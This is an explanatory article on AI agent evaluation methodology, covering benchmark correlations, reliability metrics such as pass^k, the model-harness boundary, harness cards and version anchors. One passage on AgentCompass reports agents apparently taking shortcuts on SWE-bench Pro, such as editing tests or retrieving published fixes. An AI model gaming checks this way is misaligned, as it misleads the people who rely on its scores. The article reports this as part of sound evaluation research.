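The agreement is limited, because when Shi and colleagues looked for a small set of benchmarks that could represent the rest, they needed 12 before every other benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one in the set. Even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained. A benchmark's difficulty was a poor guide to whether the others could predict its results. BigCodeBench is hard but largely predictable from the others, whereas tests of specialized work, such as FinanceAgent and LabBench, were difficult to predict.

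A strong common factor could reflect a general ability that agents use on every task. It could also reflect how developers make models. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a company that trains a larger model on more data may improve coding, chemistry and web browsing at once, even if these depend on separate skills.

How much variation the first factor explains also depends on which models researchers test. In a simple example, each benchmark score is the sum of a part common to all benchmarks, with a variance of 2, and a part specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 1. With 54 benchmarks, the first factor then explains 67% of the variation, as in the Harbor data. If researchers test only similar models, so that the variance of the common part falls to 0.2, the factor explains just 18%, although the tests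 and the skills behind them are the same. The Harbor study mixed small models with leading ones, which favors a strong common factor.

Similar test conditions add to the agreement between benchmarks. Harbor converts every benchmark to one format, including question-and-answer tests that did not originally involve tools. An agent that handles files badly can lose points on chemistry questions for that reason alone.

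In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues compared six theories about what produces such correlations, using more than 4,000 models run without harnesses. The table shows three of the theories. The misfit index measures how badly a theory reproduces the correlations between questions. The last column shows how often the theory ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in results left out of the fit.

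| Theory | Misfit index | Prediction of held-out results |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Hardy and colleagues found that combining general and specific abilities worked best overall. Separate abilities predicted held-out results better than a general ability alone, so an index that reports only general ability discards usable information. They also found that larger models did worse on some benchmarks and better on others.

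However, these 4,000 models are far from independent, because many are modified or merged copies of a few base models. This makes the structure look more certain than it is and biases it toward the largest families. About 40% of the variance was linked to model size. Correlations between finished models can't rule out a common cause, so an experiment in which training on one kind of task improved performance on unrelated ones would be better evidence for a general ability.

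In the Harbor data, the second factor separates out part of the harness's effect, but only because Shi and colleagues ran every model in two harnesses.

### Profiles of separate abilities

Evaluators can report several abilities side by side instead of one number. The progress rate in AgentBoard, a 2024 benchmark, was an early step in this direction. It is the largest share of a task's subgoals that an agent has met at any point in an attempt. For example, an agent that meets three of four subgoals scores 75%, while a pass rate would count the attempt as a failure. The progress rate can show improvement on tasks that no agent yet completes, but someone has to choose the subgoals, and an agent that takes an unexpected route may get less credit than it deserves.

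A progress rate shows how far an agent got, but not which skill it lacked. Yehudai and colleagues review tests for four skills: planning, tool use, self-reflection and memory. Researchers have divided some of these further. To call a tool, for instance, an agent must recognize that the request needs one, choose the right function and fill in its arguments. Early benchmarks scored these steps in short, single-turn tasks. Other skills are harder to isolate. Yehudai and colleagues found no standard benchmark for self-reflection, and most attempts to test it add rounds of feedback to existing benchmarks.

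Frameworks from 2025 and 2026 take their lists of abilities from human cognitive psychology, which makes it easier to compare agents with people. But psychologists derived many of those categories from how test scores vary among people, and agents may differ from one another in other ways. A person who can explain a difficult proof can normally also remember yesterday's conversation, but a language model that can explain the proof can't remember the conversation without a memory component. Evaluators would need to check that scores on tests of the same supposed ability correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities, as Hardy and colleagues did for benchmarks.

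METR's November update shows why profiles can be worth the effort. METR tested models on work that calls for judgment as well as on longer coding tasks. Newsroom America reports that the models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding horizons could keep rising for years without revealing this weakness. The judgment results also have limits, because METR's researchers scored the evaluations themselves and there is no automatic check for usefulness.

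Reporting a separate score for each ability makes each score less precise. If evaluators divide 500 tasks equally among four abilities, an agent that solves half the tasks in each has a standard error of 4.5 points per ability, twice that of its overall score. Separate scores also may not show which of two models is better. If one model scores 80 in coding and 40 in judgment, and another scores 50 and 60, the first leads by 5 points when the abilities are weighted equally but trails by 5 when judgment counts for 70% of the total.

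Whether a profile separates the model from the harness depends on how researchers test each ability. If they give a planning problem directly to a model, the result mostly measures the model. In a complete agent, the harness may handle some of the planning and nearly all of the memory, so a "memory" score could rise because a developer installed a better database. The module replacements in CapaBench come closer to separating the two, since they keep the harness's structure fixed and change which model does each job.

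### Succeeding every time

Someone who lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised wants to know whether it will handle the same request correctly tomorrow. Tau-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed, for this purpose. To estimate it from n runs of which c succeeded, evaluators calculate the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

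where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With four successes in five runs, 4 of the 10 possible groups of three are all successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Evaluators then average this over all tasks.

Suppose two agents each have a pass rate of 60%. One solves the same 60% of tasks every time, so its pass^5 is 60%. The other has a 60% chance on each task, so its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A company could give the first agent the tasks it always solves and send the rest to people, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent because there are no tasks that agent always solves.

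In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous to build a broader set of measures, with twelve metrics across four dimensions of reliability. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. An earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

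| Dimension | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do outcomes, actions and costs repeat over five identical runs? | Outcomes varied for every model; agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions? | Mostly yes for faults and formats; rewording still caused trouble for many models |
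| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but were not reliably better at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Fewer violations in newer models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gain was moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because averaging can hide rare disasters. An agent that does the worst possible damage in 1% of tasks would still have a safety score of 0.99.

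This finding seems to conflict with METR's. In the earlier table, an agent whose horizon grows from one hour to four succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks instead of 50%, which most people would call more reliable. But Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy. They measure consistency for each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The value is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

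An agent can become more useful and less consistent at the same time. For example, an old agent might always solve 40 of 100 tasks and never solve the others, while its successor always solves those 40 and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 60.

| Measure | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 40% | 70% |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| pass^5 | 40% | 42% |

The old agent's consistency is much higher, even though no user would prefer it. This effect may explain some of the flat trend, as newer models begin to sometimes solve tasks that older ones never solved. It could also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Pass^5 avoids the problem because solving a task more often can never lower it. Here it correctly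 shows that the new agent is almost no better for someone who needs five successes in a row.

Predictability has the opposite bias. Its score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that can't tell which attempts went well, and always gives its average success rate as its confidence, would score 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Higher accuracy alone therefore raises this part of the reliability score. Overall reliability still rose very little, which makes the lack of progress in consistency more credible, though the 26 airline tasks are a small sample.

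Faulty tasks can also make agents look unreliable. When Rabanser and colleagues included the 24 airline tasks with errors, agents seemed much more overconfident because the answer key marked some of their correct solutions as wrong.

Within each benchmark, every model ran in the same harness, a ReAct-style loop on GAIA and a simple tool-calling program on tau-bench. Differences between models are therefore not due to different harnesses, but they may not hold in harnesses that weren't tested. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another harness could produce a very different reliability profile. For example, a harness that automatically retries failed calls would make every model more resistant to tool faults.

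## Rules for stating what an agent score is about

METR labels its time horizons by model, and most leaderboards label their entries the same way, although each result comes from a model in a particular harness. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to state what they are comparing before they run a test. An early version of their paper, *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, instead assumed that every agent benchmark exists to measure the model, and recommended that everyone use one open-source framework, such as smolagents, with frozen copies of websites and databases.

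A revision limited this proposal to comparisons of models and left products such as Claude Code and Codex free to differ. The title then became *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, which contradicts the original assumption that it is a single target.

### The candidate and the conditions

Under the new proposal, an evaluator first draws a boundary around the candidate, which may differ between entries. Everything outside the boundary is a test condition. In a comparison of models, the boundary contains only the model, so the harness is a test condition. In a comparison of complete systems, the boundary contains the model and the harness.

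The evaluator then decides whether to fix, match, or vary each condition. A fixed condition, such as the tests that grade a patch, is identical for every candidate. A matched condition is equivalent across candidates but not identical. For example, OpenAI and Google accept different formats for tool definitions, but an evaluator can still give their models the same tools. The evaluator changes a varied condition on purpose to find out whether the result still holds.

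Results from Shi and colleagues show how this changes a leaderboard claim. On Harbor-Index, their set of 82 hard tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 28.0% in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Claude Code. Both models also ran in Terminus-2, where they scored 19.5% and 15.9%. A leaderboard might reduce all this to "GPT-5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.8", which could mean any of four things:

| Candidate | Conditions | What the results support |
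|---|---|---|
| Model | Fixed or matched | In Terminus-2, GPT-5.5 solved 16 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 13 |
| Complete system | Fixed or matched | GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 23 tasks and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code solved 17 |
| Model | Varied | Unknown, because Terminus-2 is the only harness that both models used |
| Complete system | Varied | Unknown, because neither system ran with, say, a longer time limit |

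GPT-5.5's three-task lead over Opus 4.8 in Terminus-2 could easily be chance. Even if Opus 4.8 solved nothing that GPT-5.5 failed, two equally good models would produce a 3–0 split a quarter of the time. Codex with GPT-5.5 led Claude Code with Opus 4.8 by six tasks, and if that was a 6–0 split, the best case for a real difference, two equally good systems would produce it about 3% of the time. Spending doesn't explain Codex's lead, since its run cost $178 and Claude Code's cost $269.

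The same data do support a claim across harnesses for another pair of models. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 solved 17 tasks and GLM 5.2 solved 7. In Terminus-2, Opus 4.8 solved 13 and GLM 5.2 solved 8. Opus 4.8 led in both harnesses, but its lead fell from 10 tasks in Claude Code to 5 in Terminus-2.

### Choosing a design

Suppose an evaluator has ten models and four harnesses. Running every model in one reference harness takes ten runs of the benchmark and supports claims about models in that harness. Running each model in its developer's harness also takes ten runs, but supports claims about complete systems. A full grid takes 40 runs, supports both kinds of claim, and shows whether the ranking of the models depends on the harness. Shi and colleagues compromised by running each model in Terminus-2 and one other harness. With ten models, this would take 20 runs and leave half of the grid empty.

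A small grid of models and harnesses can be cheap to run. Zhang and colleagues report a total cost of $215.79 for running three models with each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At the same average cost per cell, a grid of two models and two harnesses would cost about $96. The harness's effect on cost also varied by model. Moving from the minimal to the full harness cut the cost of running GPT-5.4 from $34 to $23, but raised the cost of running Kimi K2.6 from $24 to $34.

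### The harness card and the smallest useful grid

Zhang and colleagues accept a comparison between models only if every model runs in the same disclosed harness or the harness varies in a planned grid. In both cases, they want each benchmark submission to include a harness card, which describes the harness in seven layers. The table shortens their list and gives their own entries for the full harness in the grid.

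| Layer | What the submitter describes | Example: the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where commands run, network and file access, limits | Docker containers; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Available tools, their schemas, error messages | Task-relevant tools; short schemas; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, compression, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; keyword search for five earlier steps |
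| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping, retries, delegation | Three attempts after a failed call; return to one of the last three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs; ten saved checkpoints |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests | Self-checks; output validation; detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, secrets, human approval | A list of permitted tools |

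These fields would show many of the differences that change a score when the model stays the same. But the minimum list leaves out the text of the system prompt, the harness's version number and the model's reasoning setting. EPAM's three submissions had the same model and harness names but very different scores, and readers might not have been able to tell them apart from cards without a version number.

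Comparing two cards isn't enough to tell whether a score gap comes from the model, the harness or their interaction, although Zhang and colleagues expect readers to be able to do this. If two entries use different models and their harnesses differ in four layers, readers can identify five possible causes from the cards but can't tell how much each one contributed.

To measure the effects, an evaluator needs a grid, and the smallest that Zhang and colleagues accept has two models and two harnesses. The tasks, their order, the execution environment, the grading script, the API settings and the stopping rules must stay the same. The harnesses must differ in a way that should affect how the agent keeps information or recovers from errors. One corner of their own grid shows what such a test can find:

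| | Improved harness | Full harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 1.5 |

Kimi K2.6 leads in one harness and GLM-5.1 in the other, and their gains from the full harness differ by 7.5 points. Besides the variances and the number of reversals, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting a statistic called partial eta squared:

η² = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)

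SS_interaction measures how far the four averages depart from a sum of model and harness effects. SS_error measures how much the individual observations within each cell differ. η² therefore depends on what counts as an observation. For these four cells, it is 28.1 / (28.1 + 1.5), or 0.95, if an observation is the pass rate of a whole run, but about 0.0015 if it is a single attempt at a task. Readers can learn very little from η² unless the evaluator says which was used.

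Neither figure shows whether the 7.5-point difference would recur on new tasks. To judge that, readers need the results for each task in all four cells. If changing the harness altered about 12 results for each model, independently of the other model, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 5 points.

### What HAL and Harbor standardize

Kapoor and colleagues built HAL to standardize how evaluators run agents and record the results. A developer wraps a harness in one Python function that takes a task and returns the agent's responses. HAL can then run it on hundreds of virtual machines at once, log every model call and calculate the cost. HAL cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The published study covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. Previously, only two of those benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the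 same harness.

HAL holds the harness fixed when it compares models on a benchmark, but most of its harnesses are specific to one benchmark. A model's coding score and web-browsing score are therefore measured with different harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues also built a generalist harness, which was cheaper than the specialized ones in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually less accurate. HAL doesn't measure speed reliably, because running many attempts in parallel can trigger rate limits that ordinary users wouldn't hit.

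Harbor standardizes the tasks themselves, giving each an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution in a common format. Connecting m benchmarks to n agents one pair at a time takes m × n pieces of software. Harbor takes m + n, with one adapter per benchmark and one connection per agent. By May 2026 it supported more than 80 benchmarks and 22 agents, which required about 100 pieces of software instead of more than 1,700. The large study by Shi and colleagues cost over $300,000.

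An adapter could accidentally change a benchmark. To check for this, contributors run the same agent and model several times on the original and adapted versions and compare the average scores. An automated reviewer and two levels of human reviewers also inspect each adapter. These checks still missed the fault in the GAIA2 adapter. Even with a faithful adapter, the evaluator still chooses the harness, so a Harbor score, like any other, needs a declared candidate.

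### AgentCompass and the problem of "the same" conditions

*AgentCompass* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Shanghai AI Laboratory that separates the benchmark, harness and environment, so an evaluator can replace one without rewriting the others. It includes more than 20 benchmarks, along with harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. The researchers tested seven models on eight of the benchmarks and averaged three runs of each.

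Their settings show how hard it is to keep conditions fixed. On PinchBench, a set of office-style tasks, all seven models ran in the OpenClaw harness. Six used a version from March 2026, but Kimi K2.6 needed one from July because the older version mishandled some of its replies. On τ³-bench, a successor to tau-bench, the model under test also played the customer, so GPT-5.5, for example, served a customer played by GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues chose this to test each model in the whole interaction, but it puts the customer inside the candidate boundary, so a model could lose points by playing a confusing customer.

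The platform's scores also differed from published ones. On SWE-bench Pro in OpenHands, GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points above its published figure and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 13.6 points below. When both the developer and the benchmark's leaderboard had published a score, Chen and colleagues used whichever was closer to their own, so some gaps would have been larger against the other score. They suggest that harness versions and benchmark-specific changes may explain part of the differences. Checking this requires harness details for the published scores, and Zhang and colleagues complain that developers rarely disclose such details.

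Even well-controlled conditions don't guarantee that a score measures coding ability. When both models ran in mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.2 led Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro by 78.8% to 66.2%. However, an automated analysis flagged possible shortcuts, such as editing tests or retrieving the published fix, in 39.1% of GLM-5.2's successes and 9.7% of Opus 4.8's. If the flagged successes were counted as failures, Opus 4.8 would lead by about 60% to 48%. This adjustment is probably too harsh, because the analysis flagged suspicious actions whether or not they had produced the success.

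### Testing an agent in its own format

Developers increasingly build agents for many kinds of work, but *Ready For General Agents?*, a blog post presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that benchmarks differ in how an agent must communicate. In tau-bench it sends messages to a customer, in WebArena it clicks and types in a browser, and in Terminal-Bench it runs commands. Adapting an agent to each format can change how it works, so the scores may not reflect the agent its developers designed.

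The post proposes a "meta-protocol", a common description of tasks, actions, observations and stopping rules that software could translate into each agent's usual format. It warns against making an existing protocol the standard too early. For instance, all five agent frameworks it examined supported the Model Context Protocol's tools, but only one supported its data resources and only one its prompt templates.

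The post lists requirements for such a framework but reports no results from one. A later paper, *General Agent Evaluation* (2026), introduced a framework called Exgentic and reported results for several agents in six environments. But translation creates a new condition to match. If one agent received a task through a browser and another received it through a command line, the evaluator would have to show that neither version was easier.

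### Objections to fixed conditions

A reference harness can favor some models. On the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so choosing either as the reference would favor that company's models. Zhu and colleagues would limit the claim to the harness used, which makes it accurate, but people who repeat a ranking tend to drop such limits.

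A safer rule would be to test models in two reference harnesses with different designs and rank one model above another only if it scores higher in both. In the AgentCompass results for SWE-bench Pro, GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.8 in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, so an evaluator would rank it higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 10.7 points in mini-SWE-agent but trails it by 3.9 in OpenHands, so the evaluator would leave those two unranked.

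Critics also worry that standards will slow the development of new harnesses. Zhu and colleagues reply that their rules apply only to controlled comparisons of models, and they point to Formula 1, where teams keep innovating under strict technical rules. But racing teams also design their cars around those rules, and developers could likewise train models for the reference harness, which would raise scores there more than elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues add that a locked harness hides gains from better harnesses. Separate rankings for complete systems would show those gains, but would not prevent developers from training models for the reference harness.

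Others object that dividing a deployed agent into a model and a harness is artificial because customers use them together. Zhang and colleagues agree about deployment. Someone buying Claude Code mainly needs to know how well the whole product works, but a company that plans to build its own harness needs to compare models. If a developer offers a model only inside a finished product, outsiders can't make that comparison and should claim nothing about the model alone.

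Fixed environments are also less realistic than live ones. Zhu and colleagues accept this and see controlled tests as a supplement to trials in real use. They note that by the time researchers replaced BrowseComp's live web with stored documents, a substantial portion of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible.

### Linking old and new versions

Any standard will need revision, because providers change their APIs and some early choices turn out to be poor. For example, the first version of Zhu and colleagues' paper recommended pass@k as a measure of robustness, although an agent passes by that measure even if it succeeds only once in k attempts.

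To keep old results useful, Zhu and colleagues propose anchor systems, which evaluators run under both the old and the new version. Because the anchors themselves haven't changed, a change in their scores estimates the effect of the revision. Suppose one anchor rises from 40% to 50% and another from 60% to 69%. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), both have risen by about 0.4. A new system that scores 80% under the new version would then have scored about 73% under the old one:

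ln(0.80 / 0.20) − 0.4 ≈ 0.99, which corresponds to 73%

If one anchor had gained 0.1 and the other 0.7, no single correction would work, because the revision would have helped some systems more than others. Evaluators would have to rerun the systems they wanted to compare.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the same harness on the original SWE-bench and on SWE-bench Verified. The test worked much like an anchor between the two sets and showed that the new one was easier for that system. With only one anchor, though, nobody could tell whether other systems' scores would shift by the same amount.

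Anchors have to stay available and unchanged, which favors models with downloadable weights, run with saved copies of the harness and inference engine. Kapoor and colleagues found that companies sometimes replace the model behind an API without notice. But cheap anchors may be too weak. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro in Terminus-2 on Harbor-Index costs about $35, but the model solves only 3 of the 82 tasks, too few to measure a shift.

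Evaluators also need to add stronger anchors before the old ones become uninformative. Each link between versions adds its own error. If every link has an independent standard error of 2 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 2 × √4 = 4 points.

### When a model writes its own harness

A candidate boundary is easiest to draw when people write the harness and the model only runs inside it, which is no longer always the case. Zhang and colleagues cite several programs that search for better harness code automatically, including Meta-Harness and AutoHarness. In Agentic Harness Engineering, an agent improved a coding harness over ten rounds.

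If an agent stops rewriting its harness before the test, evaluators can save the finished harness and treat it like any other. They should also report which model wrote it, how much the search cost and which tasks it used. An agent that tuned its harness on the test tasks would have the same unfair advantage as a human developer who did so. Zhang and colleagues report that harnesses from Agentic Harness Engineering also helped models from other families, so a harness written by a model can be at least partly separated from that model.

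The boundary between model and harness is harder to draw if the model changes its harness during the test. The new code is then part of the model's work, much like a script it writes to solve a task. A fair comparison could give each model the same starting harness, budget and permission to edit, and let the later versions of the harness differ.

If an agent's changes to its harness carry over from one task to the next, the attempts are no longer independent. An edit made on the tenth task could help or ruin the agent's work on all the later ones. The score would then depend on the order of the tasks, and the usual standard error would be wrong. Evaluators could restore the original harness after every task, but that would remove any benefit from learning. To measure that benefit, they would need to keep the changes and run the full set of tasks several times in different orders.

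Testing every model in every harness can separate skill at writing a harness from skill at working in one. Suppose models A and B each write a harness, both harnesses are saved, and each model then attempts new tasks in both. If A and B do equally well in either harness but both score higher in A's, then A's advantage is in writing harnesses. An ordinary leaderboard would show only each model's score in its own harness, where A beats B, and readers would probably conclude that A was better at the tasks.
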